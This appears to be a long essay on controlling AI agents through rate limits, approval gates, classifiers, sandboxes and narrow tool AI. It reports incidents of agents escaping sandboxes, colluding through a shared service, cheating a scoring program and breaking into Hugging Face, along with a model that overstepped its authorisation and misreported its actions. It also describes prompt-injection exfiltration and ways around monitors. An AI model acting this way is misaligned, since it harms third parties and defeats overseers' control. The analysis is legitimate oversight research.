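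The exchanges' own limits weren't coordinated either. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, Duffy testified, orders went to electronic markets with fewer buyers. The market-wide circuit breaker wasn't triggered, because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10 per cent and the threshold at that time of day was 20 per cent. The following month the SEC approved a common rule. All American exchanges would halt trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

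### Throttles, kill functions and speed bumps

European rules combine several limits so that firms don't depend on a single trigger. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have, among other things:

- *Message limits*, which stop a firm from sending an excessive number of orders, changes and cancellations.
- *Execution throttles*, which switch a trading system off after it has applied a strategy a set number of times. A designated employee has to switch it back on.
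- *Real-time alerts*, which must reach the monitoring staff within five seconds of the event.
- *A kill function*, with which the firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for every order.

In the formula, message limits lower r, alerts and kill functions shorten T, and throttles set a budget. Firms choose most of the values themselves. They must test their systems each year at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months, and they must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. The regulation imposes these duties but doesn't measure how much harm they prevent. A kill function can't undo completed trades.

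Exchanges must also limit traffic. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to cap the number of orders per second. They must publish their policies but can keep the cap secret, which makes it harder for a trader to stay just below it.

Several exchanges have also proposed deliberate delays, known as speed bumps, to counter traders who profit only from being first. When the price of an S&P 500 future changes in Chicago, offers to trade related shares and funds elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast traders race to accept the old offers before their owners can cancel them. A short delay on incoming orders can give the owners time to cancel. Exchanges could also collect orders for a short interval and execute them together, so arriving a few microseconds earlier brings no advantage.

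*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measures what these races cost, using nine weeks of messages to and from the London Stock Exchange in 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, which show only the winner of a race, these messages include the failed attempts to trade or cancel. An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day. The winner's lead was most often 5 to 10 millionths of a second.

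An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, and that ending them would reduce the cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade at once, by 17 per cent. They based these estimates on the races and did not measure what happened after an exchange introduced a delay.

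The same economists note that the move from human to electronic trading has made trading cheaper overall. The evidence therefore supports ending the race over microseconds, but not slowing trading to human speed. AI agents will probably use speed both to beat each other and to finish useful work sooner. If a thousand agents compete for the same concert tickets, slowing them all down does buyers little harm, since the number of tickets stays the same. But if an agent is repairing a company's software, a delay makes customers wait longer for the repair.

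### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

An exchange can pause a market because every order in that market passes through its computers. AI agents act through a huge number of websites, servers and programs, so no single operator can halt them all. Exchanges also know much more than websites do about who is acting. By 2010, Duffy's company had more than 10,000 registered automated trading systems and could monitor each of them. A website often can't tell whether a visitor is an AI agent, let alone who owns it.

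A sudden fall in price is also a much clearer sign of trouble than most of what agents do. An agent that deletes 500 files could be making a disastrous mistake or doing exactly what its user asked. Markets can also reverse some of the damage, whereas the leak of a password can't be undone. After the flash crash, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel all trades that were 60 per cent or more away from earlier prices.

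The five-second pause is a poor model for agents. If it worked, that was because other traders used the time to place orders. An agent that has misread its instructions will probably continue making the same mistake after five seconds unless a person or another program has corrected it. The mutual fund's program could only follow its formula, but a capable agent may also look for a way around its limit, such as packing many steps into one script.

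### Budgets and halts for AI agents

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 apply many of the same ideas to AI agents. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many servers. The design gives each agent and each session a budget for tool calls, tokens, spending and the number of changes within a set time. A circuit breaker hands the problem to a person if the agent repeatedly fails to repair the same thing, repeatedly tries something the rules forbid, or makes a change that doesn't improve whatever prompted the repair. These triggers depend on results as well as speed, so they can also catch an agent that makes mistakes slowly.

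Limits on spending are easier to set. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system of agents that write software together, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 of tokens before anyone noticed. It estimates that ten or more agents failing at once could waste over $100 an hour. It recommends limiting a standard task to 50,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, with a warning at 80 per cent of the budget, a slowdown at 90 per cent and a halt at 100 per cent. At the normal prices of Claude Opus 4.6, a task that used its whole budget would cost 50 cents, about a thirtieth of what the runaway agent spent.

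The system in *From Skills to Talent* (2026) organises agents like the staff of a company. By default, a task goes to a higher supervisor after three rounds of review and counts as failed after an hour. All work pauses once the total cost exceeds a budget, and adding agents doesn't increase that budget. The paper claims that these rules guarantee that every job ends within a bounded time and cost, but only if the model, its tools and any outside services stop when told to.

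Spending is a poor measure of danger. An agent can delete a database with a few tokens, while a harmless summary of a thousand documents may take millions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore gives several reasons to consult a person, including overspending, a low chance of success and any irreversible action. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, adds a risk budget to its budgets for tool calls, tokens and time. The risk budget limits the risk that an agent's changes will break the operator's rules. This is closer to what operators care about, but estimating risk is much harder than counting tokens.

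*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes circuit breakers for a whole economy of agents that trade with one another. Possible warning signs are a rapid rise in transactions, a group of agents taking over an unusual share of some resource, and a burst of newly created tools. The response could start with higher fees or rate limits for the fastest agents and escalate to pausing all non-essential activity. These circuit breakers would deal with a thousand slow agents as well as one fast agent. But they apply inside what the paper calls an economic sandbox, so they depend on the agents staying where the operator can observe and stop them.

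All these limits have drawbacks even when they work. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that halting a runaway agent keeps a service available but abandons the task, and that quotas and throttles reduce the quality of the output and need careful tuning. A sudden halt can also do damage. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. Agents need something like the European rule on orderly shutdown, such as an automatic return to the last saved version.

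According to the survey, nobody has yet solved the problem of coordinating limits across agents, tools and tasks without making the limits brittle or preventing useful work. One partial answer is to tie every quota to a verified owner, so that a hundred agents with the same owner share one allowance. That makes the owner easier to hold accountable but adds administration.

The evidence for limits on agents is much weaker than the evidence from markets. The $15 loss is a single case, and the thresholds are recommendations or default settings, so an operator should treat them as starting points. Trying a budget still has little downside, because it doesn't slow an agent that stays within it, but a low rate cap slows every task, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong.

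### Slow defenders and fast attackers

The main objection to slowing AI agents is that attackers won't slow theirs. If an attacker's agent takes 50 actions a second and a defender's takes one every ten seconds, the attacker can act 500 times for each action the defender takes. A rule that only careful organisations obey could therefore make those organisations easier to attack.

Some defences need to act faster than people can. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) gives as examples blocking a burst of attempts to log in with stolen passwords, diverting a flood of hostile traffic, and isolating a computer that is sending secret data to an outsider. The paper argues that if a person had to approve each action, the approvals would be only for show, and organisations would eventually remove them. The same is true outside computer security. Sandberg mentions Japan's earthquake warning system, which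 stops trains before the shaking reaches them, and airbags, whose control units decide whether to inflate them within 15 to 30 milliseconds of a crash.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes an "action envelope" of actions that a machine may take without waiting for approval. An accountable person decides in advance which kinds of action the machine may take at full speed, and within what bounds. The organisation must be able to reverse every action in the envelope soon enough to tolerate the consequences, and people review the actions afterwards. The machine needs approval for anything outside the envelope, and it may not take an outside action that can't wait for approval.

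This answers much of the objection, because the defender can still act fast where speed matters most. If the cap counts only actions that change something, a defender's agent can also read records and look for the intruder without a speed limit. But a reversible action isn't always harmless. A hospital can reconnect a computer after an hour, but a patient may have needed it during that hour. Pauses that are sensible individually can also do harm together, as they did in the flash crash. An envelope should therefore limit the number of actions as well as their type, for example by letting an agent isolate five computers before it has to call someone.

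Attackers can abuse an exemption too. An intruder who knows which warning signs make the defender's agent isolate a computer could fake them to make the defender shut down its own network. An intruder who takes control of the agent also gets its exemption. These dangers are a reason to exempt specific actions rather than whole agents or companies, since anyone can call an agent defensive.

European trading rules include a narrower exemption. If a firm's controls block an order the firm still wants to send, staff may temporarily override them for that specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk managers must check the override, and a designated person must authorise it. This procedure would be too slow against an attack that lasts seconds, but it suits emergencies that leave a few minutes. For anything faster, people have to decide beforehand, as they do with an action envelope.

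The objection also applies mainly to limits that owners place on their own agents. Limits set by the receiving system slow attackers too, because they don't require the sender's agreement. An exchange can throttle every trader's orders, and a website can restrict how often anyone tries to log in. An attacker can respond by spreading the attempts over many accounts, so the website has to work out which accounts belong together, much as anyone enforcing a cap on an owner's agents has to count all the copies.

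## Requiring approval and confining what an agent can reach

A rate limit slows both harmless and disastrous commands. An approval gate makes the agent stop before certain steps until a person permits them, so the person can judge which are harmless. The leash that Schulman proposed in 2023 is an unusually demanding gate because it would require more than clicking "OK". The AI might first have to teach the person some background and then quiz them to check that they understood.

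Schulman imagined a future in which alignment has mostly succeeded. AI systems would do roughly what people intend, but they would also do nearly every job better than people, so companies, armies and governments would have strong reasons to let them make more and more decisions. The leash would keep people in charge of the important ones. He thought it could also help in present systems, because an assistant that asks before it spends money or gives login details to another website is harder for a fraudster to exploit. Developers could also practice on such cases.

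He called the proposal "deeply flawed". Somebody has to define a consequential action, and his examples of large payments and dismissals don't settle whether actions such as deleting a file or publishing a press release would count. He expected pressure to drop the restriction for the sake of speed, but worried more that occupations would lobby to keep AI out, which could deprive society of much of AI's benefit.

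### What waiting for approval costs

The time an agent needs for a job with approvals is

T = A + n(w + r)

A job that needs approvals takes A + n(w + r) minutes, where A is the time the AI spends working, n is the number of requests, w is the wait before someone looks at a request, and r is the time that person takes to read it and decide. Suppose the AI works for 12 minutes and makes ten requests, each with 4 minutes of waiting and 1 minute of reading. The job takes 12 + 10 × 5 = 62 minutes. An AI ten times as fast does its own part in 1.2 minutes, but the job still takes about 51 minutes, a saving of only 17 per cent.

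The table compares this with other ways of asking. The rows with a quiz assume that each request takes 20 minutes in total, because the person has to learn something first.

| How the agent asks | AI works 12 minutes | AI ten times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten requests, 5 minutes each | 62 minutes | 51 minutes |
| All ten questions in one request (4 minutes' wait, 10 minutes' reading) | 26 minutes | 15 minutes |
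| Ten requests with a quiz | 212 minutes | 201 minutes |
| One request with a quiz | 32 minutes | 21 minutes |

Asking everything at once saves a lot of time, but it works only if the later questions don't depend on earlier answers. A person reviewing ten commands in a row may also look less closely at each. A gate as strict as Schulman's is practical if the agent rarely has to ask, but not if it has to ask about every command.

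Some of the waiting doesn't slow the overall work, since a person can supervise several agents and read one's request while the others work. Reading time is harder to avoid. At a minute per request, one person can read 60 requests an hour, enough for six of these jobs, however fast the AI is. A company that wants 60 jobs an hour needs ten people who do nothing but read requests, unless they read faster or skip some.

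Waiting for approval matters much less when the work that follows is slow anyway. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an article in the Understanding AI newsletter from before the incidents of 2026, gives the example of a factory. An AI might someday draw a perfect blueprint in five minutes, but builders would still need months, so a week of review would hardly delay the opening. The review might also improve the design, because a chief executive who sees a concrete plan may notice that she left something out of her instructions. Schulman's gate therefore suits large investments better than the commands of a coding agent.

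### Whether people really check

Users of Claude Code approve about 93 per cent of its requests, and experienced users often turn approvals off. Understanding AI gives a first-hand account of this approval fatigue. Its writer often didn't understand what the agent was trying to do or why, soon got annoyed, and gave it blanket permission for many common commands.

Experienced users interrupt the agent more often instead, but Anthropic warns that this works only if the user is technical and attentive enough to notice the agent going off course. Noticing this becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands and when one user runs several agents. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* also reproduces Anthropic's finding that, in the longest sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

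A company can instead leave the agent alone while it works and check the result, which reduces n in the formula to one. Programmers already do this with pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can read before anyone merges them. Understanding AI expected that programmers would have more time for these reviews once agents took over the routine coding.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer asked for merged pull requests per engineer to double within a year, with the help of AI. The firm met that target in the tenth month. By then it had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

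| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the fall in human review came from reviews with a comment. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. This is better evidence of weak oversight than a high approval rate is, because writing a comment takes at least some attention. It isn't proof, since a careful reviewer may find nothing to comment on.

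The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Automated review may have caught what people used to catch, or the harm may take longer to appear. The firm had no spending limit on AI tools, and one with a limit might have produced less code for its reviewers to read.

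Public software projects show some of the same pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects closed most pull requests by people working with AI without any explicit review. More than two-thirds of these came from contributors who didn't own any of the code concerned, and projects approved their work faster and with less scrutiny than that of core members. When people worked without AI, core members' work was the faster to be approved and the less scrutinised. When people do review AI-written code, they go through 11.8 per cent more rounds than on human-written code, according to an analysis of 278,790 review conversations cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026).

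Schulman's quiz would at least show whether somebody had understood a request, which approval rates can't. An easier check would be to slip in a few requests that everyone ought to refuse and count how many people approve them. This adds a little reading, but lets an operator see whether the approval step still works.

### Letting a classifier approve

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces most human approvals with a classifier. Read-only actions go through automatically, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. The classifier checks all other actions in two stages. A quick filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage then rechecks whatever the filter flags.

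Anthropic tested this on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. The quick filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the two stages missed 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a vague request to clean up as permission to overwrite shared work.

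If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 actions will include ten dangerous ones. At these rates, the classifier stops about eight of them and lets two through, and it also blocks about 40 harmless actions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one extra attempt. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the work stops until a person looks at it.

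The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. Under Schulman's leash, by contrast, the AI requesting permission also teaches the person who grants it. A reader commenting on the Understanding AI article objects that a highly capable AI might simply persuade people to approve its plans, for example by producing good plans so reliably that people stop checking them carefully. An approval step would be safer if it gave the person some information the agent didn't write, such as a separate program's list of the files a command will change.

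### Sandboxes, allow-lists and least privilege

The other approach is to limit beforehand what the agent can reach, so that it rarely needs to ask for approval. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege, and under it each person or program gets only the access its job requires. An employee may get a key to her own office but not to her colleagues' offices. Understanding AI argues that this is easier with agents than with people. Employees do many jobs in a week, so narrow permissions get in their way, but a company can start a fresh copy of an agent for every task and give it only the access that task needs.

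Claude Code's sandbox has two boundaries. The operating system lets the agent's commands change files only in the folder where it is working. All network traffic goes through a separate program, which checks each destination against a list of permitted sites. Anthropic explains that the sandbox needs both boundaries, because an agent with open network access could send out secret files, and an agent that could change any file could easily break out of the sandbox and get network access. The operating system applies the same rules to every program the agent starts, so the agent can't get around them by packing many steps into one script, as it could with a simple limit on the number of commands.

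Permissions can limit what an agent does with the things it can reach. Claude Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, with read and write access, or with write access but no deletion. When Claude Code runs on Anthropic's servers, the user's password for the code repository never enters the sandbox. A separate service checks that the agent is changing only the agreed part of the repository, then adds the password.

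Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission requests by 84 per cent in its own use. With the same cut, the job in the first table would need 1.6 requests on average instead of ten, and would take 20 minutes instead of 62. The faster AI would take about 9 minutes, so the AI's speed would start to matter again. But Anthropic's engineers may do work that suits a sandbox unusually well, and the figure doesn't measure how many accidents the sandbox prevented.

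Unless someone changes the settings, the sandbox blocks tasks that need the network or the rest of the user's computer, such as testing a program against a live service or repairing a fault elsewhere on the machine. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because every new ability needs configuring. Cowork's first version ran add-on tools inside its virtual machine. Tools that had to work with another program on the user's computer, such as a database, couldn't run there, so Anthropic later moved all such local tools outside.

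Each exception expands what an agent can reach, sometimes by more than it seems. Cowork's allow-list included Anthropic's own online service, which the product needs to work. An outsider showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent send a user's documents to someone else's account on that service. Anthropic has since closed this gap and concluded that allowing a site means allowing everything the site can do, including things nobody considered when adding it to the list.

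Users may also overestimate what a sandbox covers. Anthropic's documentation warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts only the commands the agent runs, and that the agent's file tools and add-ons still work directly on the user's computer. Putting the whole agent in a container, a more complete kind of sandbox, restricts those too.

A boundary can stop things that neither a well-behaved model nor an attentive user would notice. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included a request to send out passwords. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. It was behaving as it should, because the order came from its own user, and a classifier that looks for what the user intended would not have flagged it. A sandbox that kept the passwords out of reach or blocked the connection would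 have stopped it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents escaped their sandboxes while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. They used the service to leave each other messages and reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An unreleased research model did most of this.

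*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days of investigation at OpenAI by two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and a Redwood Research employee. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on any task in the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it.

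OpenAI attributes the agents' persistence partly to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating but wrongly thought the scoring program required more, so the break-in didn't raise their scores.

Some agents refused to take part. One agent noted in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. It had stopped for approval, much as Schulman's leash requires, but accepted approval from an agent that had no authority to give it. An approval gate needs to verify who is giving approval, and it can't do that with a message any agent can write.

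OpenAI had left out several safeguards that its customers' systems have. In later tests, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding computers fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran it with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved the monitor after the incident, using what it had learned about this kind of behaviour, which weakens the claim.

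Staff had seen warning signs in late May, when one team noticed an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. But the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know what the messages meant, and they repaired the service and restarted the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" these signs. The outside investigators couldn't determine how serious that failure was. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the public account of the earlier weeks comes from OpenAI alone.

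Afterwards, OpenAI made its sandboxes more isolated and required monitoring of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI wants the shutdown to eventually be automatic.

On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. That is five times the 30-minute response time OpenAI had announced a month earlier, though it may not have classed this alert as one of the most severe. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The monitor was fast enough to be useful, but the delay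 in stopping the agent removed most of the benefit.

### Models that don't stop to ask

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for similar behaviour under controlled conditions. It found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on. According to Mint, the institute stressed that the tests were simulations and attacked no real systems. The results therefore don't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use.

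OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also gave less accurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

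Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls model laziness, or giving up before a task is finished. Jain said it was hard to find the right balance between keeping an agent within its permissions and letting it push through obstacles. A missing password, for example, is an obstacle to finishing the job, but someone may have withheld it on purpose to keep the agent out. Users usually notice when an agent gives up too early, but they are less likely to notice when it oversteps, especially if it leaves that out of its report.

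This is a serious problem for Schulman's leash. He thought developers could probably use the methods of 2023 to train a model to ask before taking consequential steps. Three years later, OpenAI had a model that was more capable than its predecessor but worse at asking. However, OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before release and accepted the delay. So a limit that a model enforces on itself can still be useful, provided the developer retests it with every new version and is willing to hold a model back.

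### Trusting the agent or trusting the settings

Approval gates don't have to depend on the model's cooperation. Claude Code's permission system stops a command whether or not the model asks for permission, whereas Schulman's leash works only if the model asks. Building the gate outside the model avoids the problem OpenAI had with GPT-6.1 Astra. But an outside program can only recognise actions that someone has specified in advance, so "ask before doing anything that seriously affects a person" is harder to enforce this way than "ask before running any command".

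A sandbox doesn't need cooperation either, but it depends on all the software at its edge. Anthropic reports that the widely used isolation software in its products has been reliable, while a component it wrote itself failed. At OpenAI, the weak point was a service that had internet access for a legitimate purpose. Both companies had deliberately made an opening so that the agent could do its work. The reader who worried about persuasion also warned that a sandbox holds only an AI that can't hack its way out. OpenAI's experience largely supports this for models that are good at finding flaws.

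Running many agents makes this worse. Suppose each agent has only a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

If the successful agent can tell the others, all 1,200 will soon escape. A flaw in a shared service is therefore far more dangerous than the same flaw in a sandbox that only one agent uses. Giving each agent its own copy of such services costs more, but it keeps one agent's discovery from immediately helping the rest.

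Training and boundaries can also support each other. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising an impossible task and stopping, which gives them less incentive to try to get past the boundaries. Claude Code's sandbox sends the user a request when the agent needs something outside it, so the user approves only the few steps that cross the boundary. With an average of 1.6 requests per job instead of ten, a person could spend 25 minutes on each request, enough time for Schulman's lesson and quiz. Including a 4-minute wait before each request, the job would take about 58 minutes, less than the original 62.

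## Building AI for narrow purposes

A sandbox fails if the agent inside it is good enough at finding flaws in software. Developers could avoid this problem by building systems that lack that ability. A program that can only predict the shapes of proteins won't break into another company's servers, even without a sandbox.

Aguirre bases a policy on this idea. He doubts that his cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would prevent AGI, so he adds rules that depend on three properties. Autonomy is independence of action, generality is the range of tasks a system can handle, and intelligence is how well it does them. In March 2025 he wrote that only humans combined high levels of all three, and he sees the most acute danger in AI systems that reach this "triple-intersection". They would face the strictest liability and regulation, while a system that clearly lacks one of the properties would face lighter rules.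 That leaves three permitted pairs:

- *Autonomy and generality without high intelligence.* Aguirre's example is a personal assistant that can run all sorts of errands by itself but has limited abilities.
- *Autonomy and high intelligence without generality.* A self-driving car steers without asking anyone, but it can't negotiate a contract.
- *Generality and high intelligence without autonomy.* An "oracle" could answer expert questions on any subject but leave every action to people.

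Aguirre's examples of systems with only one of the properties are a program that bids in auctions, a small language model, and AlphaGo, which the AI company DeepMind built to play the board game Go. He considers these the least troublesome. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but take far more effort to manage.

Aguirre calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" as long as people can control them, but he doesn't claim they are safe. He compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. A chainsaw can injure people, but it doesn't attack on its own. He would place an expert AI for virology under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive, presumably because a person could act on its advice.

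All three properties come in degrees, so a developer must be able to show that a system falls short on one of them. Aguirre wants a guarantee for any system that does act by itself, consisting of a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide this, for example by showing that people can always shut a program down. Such proofs currently work only for fairly short programs and simple properties, so regulators would have to rely mostly on tests.

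### Three designs that leave something out

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell described a tool AI in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating

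a* = arg max P(a, D)

Both a tool and an agent use data to calculate which action would maximize some quantity, such as the speed of a journey. The tool then explains that action and the main alternatives to a person, whereas the agent carries the action out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in most or all modern software, so they could build an AGI that only advises. He expected it to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

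This protection depends on people judging the advice. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reader thought driving directions were probably fine but worried about big, complicated plans that people follow without understanding them. But a tool that millions of people obey affects the world much as an agent does, even if it only gives driving directions. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that countless drivers follow Google Maps, which changes the traffic and can make some areas worse to drive in.

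In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed dividing AI into services that each perform a bounded task. A translation service, for example, takes in a text and produces a translation, which completes its task. It may draw on vast knowledge of history, psychology or chemistry, because these can improve a translation. But it has no goal beyond the current text, so it has no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off.

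Drexler expected such services to cover almost everything people want from AI, including the development of new services. He also separated development from use. The translator has no way to redesign itself, so engineers can test a stable product before they release it. Some services could be agents, but each would have a defined job.

Drexler revisited the report four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought its abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. Companies do separate training from use, as he described, but they sell the same general model for translation, programming and conversation. A model that remembers a user's earlier requests also has a less clearly bounded task than his translator.

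*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that is general and highly intelligent but doesn't pursue goals in the world. One part would develop theories that explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability to show how uncertain it is.

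An ordinary chatbot learns to imitate human writing and please its users, while a Scientist AI would learn to explain what it observes. This matters because imitation can bring back behaviour the designers wanted to leave out. Gwern thought this problem was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early language model trained only to predict text, could play the role of an agent.

A Scientist AI could help researchers choose the experiment that best distinguishes between two theories, which the researchers would then run themselves. It could also supervise agents by estimating the probability that each action an agent proposed would cause harm. The system would block the action if the probability exceeded a threshold.

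Choosing the threshold would be difficult. Suppose it is one in 10,000 and an agent takes 10,000 actions that each carry exactly that risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 63 per cent. The threshold therefore has to fall as the number of actions rises, and the risk estimates have to be accurate even for very rare events. Bengio and colleagues present a research plan, not a finished system, so their paper doesn't show whether a Scientist AI would match the abilities of models trained in the usual way.

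### Why users turn tools into agents

Gwern argues that tools won't remain tools, because people want results more than advice. A traveller wants to arrive, and directions are only a means to that. Waiting for people also limits the benefit of a faster AI, as it does with approval gates. By a rule known as Amdahl's law, the overall gain in speed is

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

where h is the share of the original time that people take and s is how many times faster the AI's share becomes. Gwern's example is a trading program in which a person accounts for half the time each decision takes. If the program becomes ten times as fast, decisions speed up only 1.8 times, and no improvement to the program can ever more than double their speed. The faster the AI gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

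Competition makes this worse, since a trader who keeps a person in the loop loses to one who doesn't. Drexler accepts this for tactical decisions, where a faster reaction can win a battle or a trade, but not for strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate the advice. Gwern's argument is therefore strong for trading, computer security and much programming, but weaker for large, slow decisions.

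People may also contribute less as AI improves. Gwern describes chess tournaments where people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players let the computer choose most moves, and by around 2007 a growing share of wins came from human errors, including mouse slips. But chess has fixed rules and an agreed way to win. When a family asks an AI to plan a parent's care, people also contribute by deciding what counts as a good result.

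Removing the person takes little technical effort. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* described doing so routinely. The administrator would first write a program that answered a question, then, once it was reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. The administrator learned to do this without causing damage only after long experience and many errors. Claude Code's users do something similar when they switch off its approval prompts.

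According to *Tools want to become agents*, a planning tool might recommend that its user let it act instead of only giving advice. Someone who asks an AI for the best plan will want the plan to make good use of every available resource, including the AI itself. The user could refuse such a plan or rule it out beforehand, but would then have to settle for one that the tool rates lower.

All this makes a voluntary restriction on autonomy unstable, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to a command line. A legal restriction is still possible. Gwern himself acknowledges that regulation or fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to continue.

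### Whether agents also learn more

Gwern also objects that tools will be less intelligent than agents. His proof is that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, in which case it does as well as a tool, and it does better whenever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful. It also compares only performance, so it doesn't address whether the extra performance is worth the extra risk.

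Acting helps a system learn because it lets the system choose what to learn from. Gwern gives the example of an image classifier trained on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat. More dogs will teach it very little, but it will improve quickly if it can choose to train on more photographs of cats. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became better than any human by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in those games.

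AlphaGo also shows how developers might answer the objection. During training, its moves affected only a simulated board, and the finished program can only play Go. Developers can therefore train a system by trial and error without selling a general agent, as Drexler's separation of development and use suggests.

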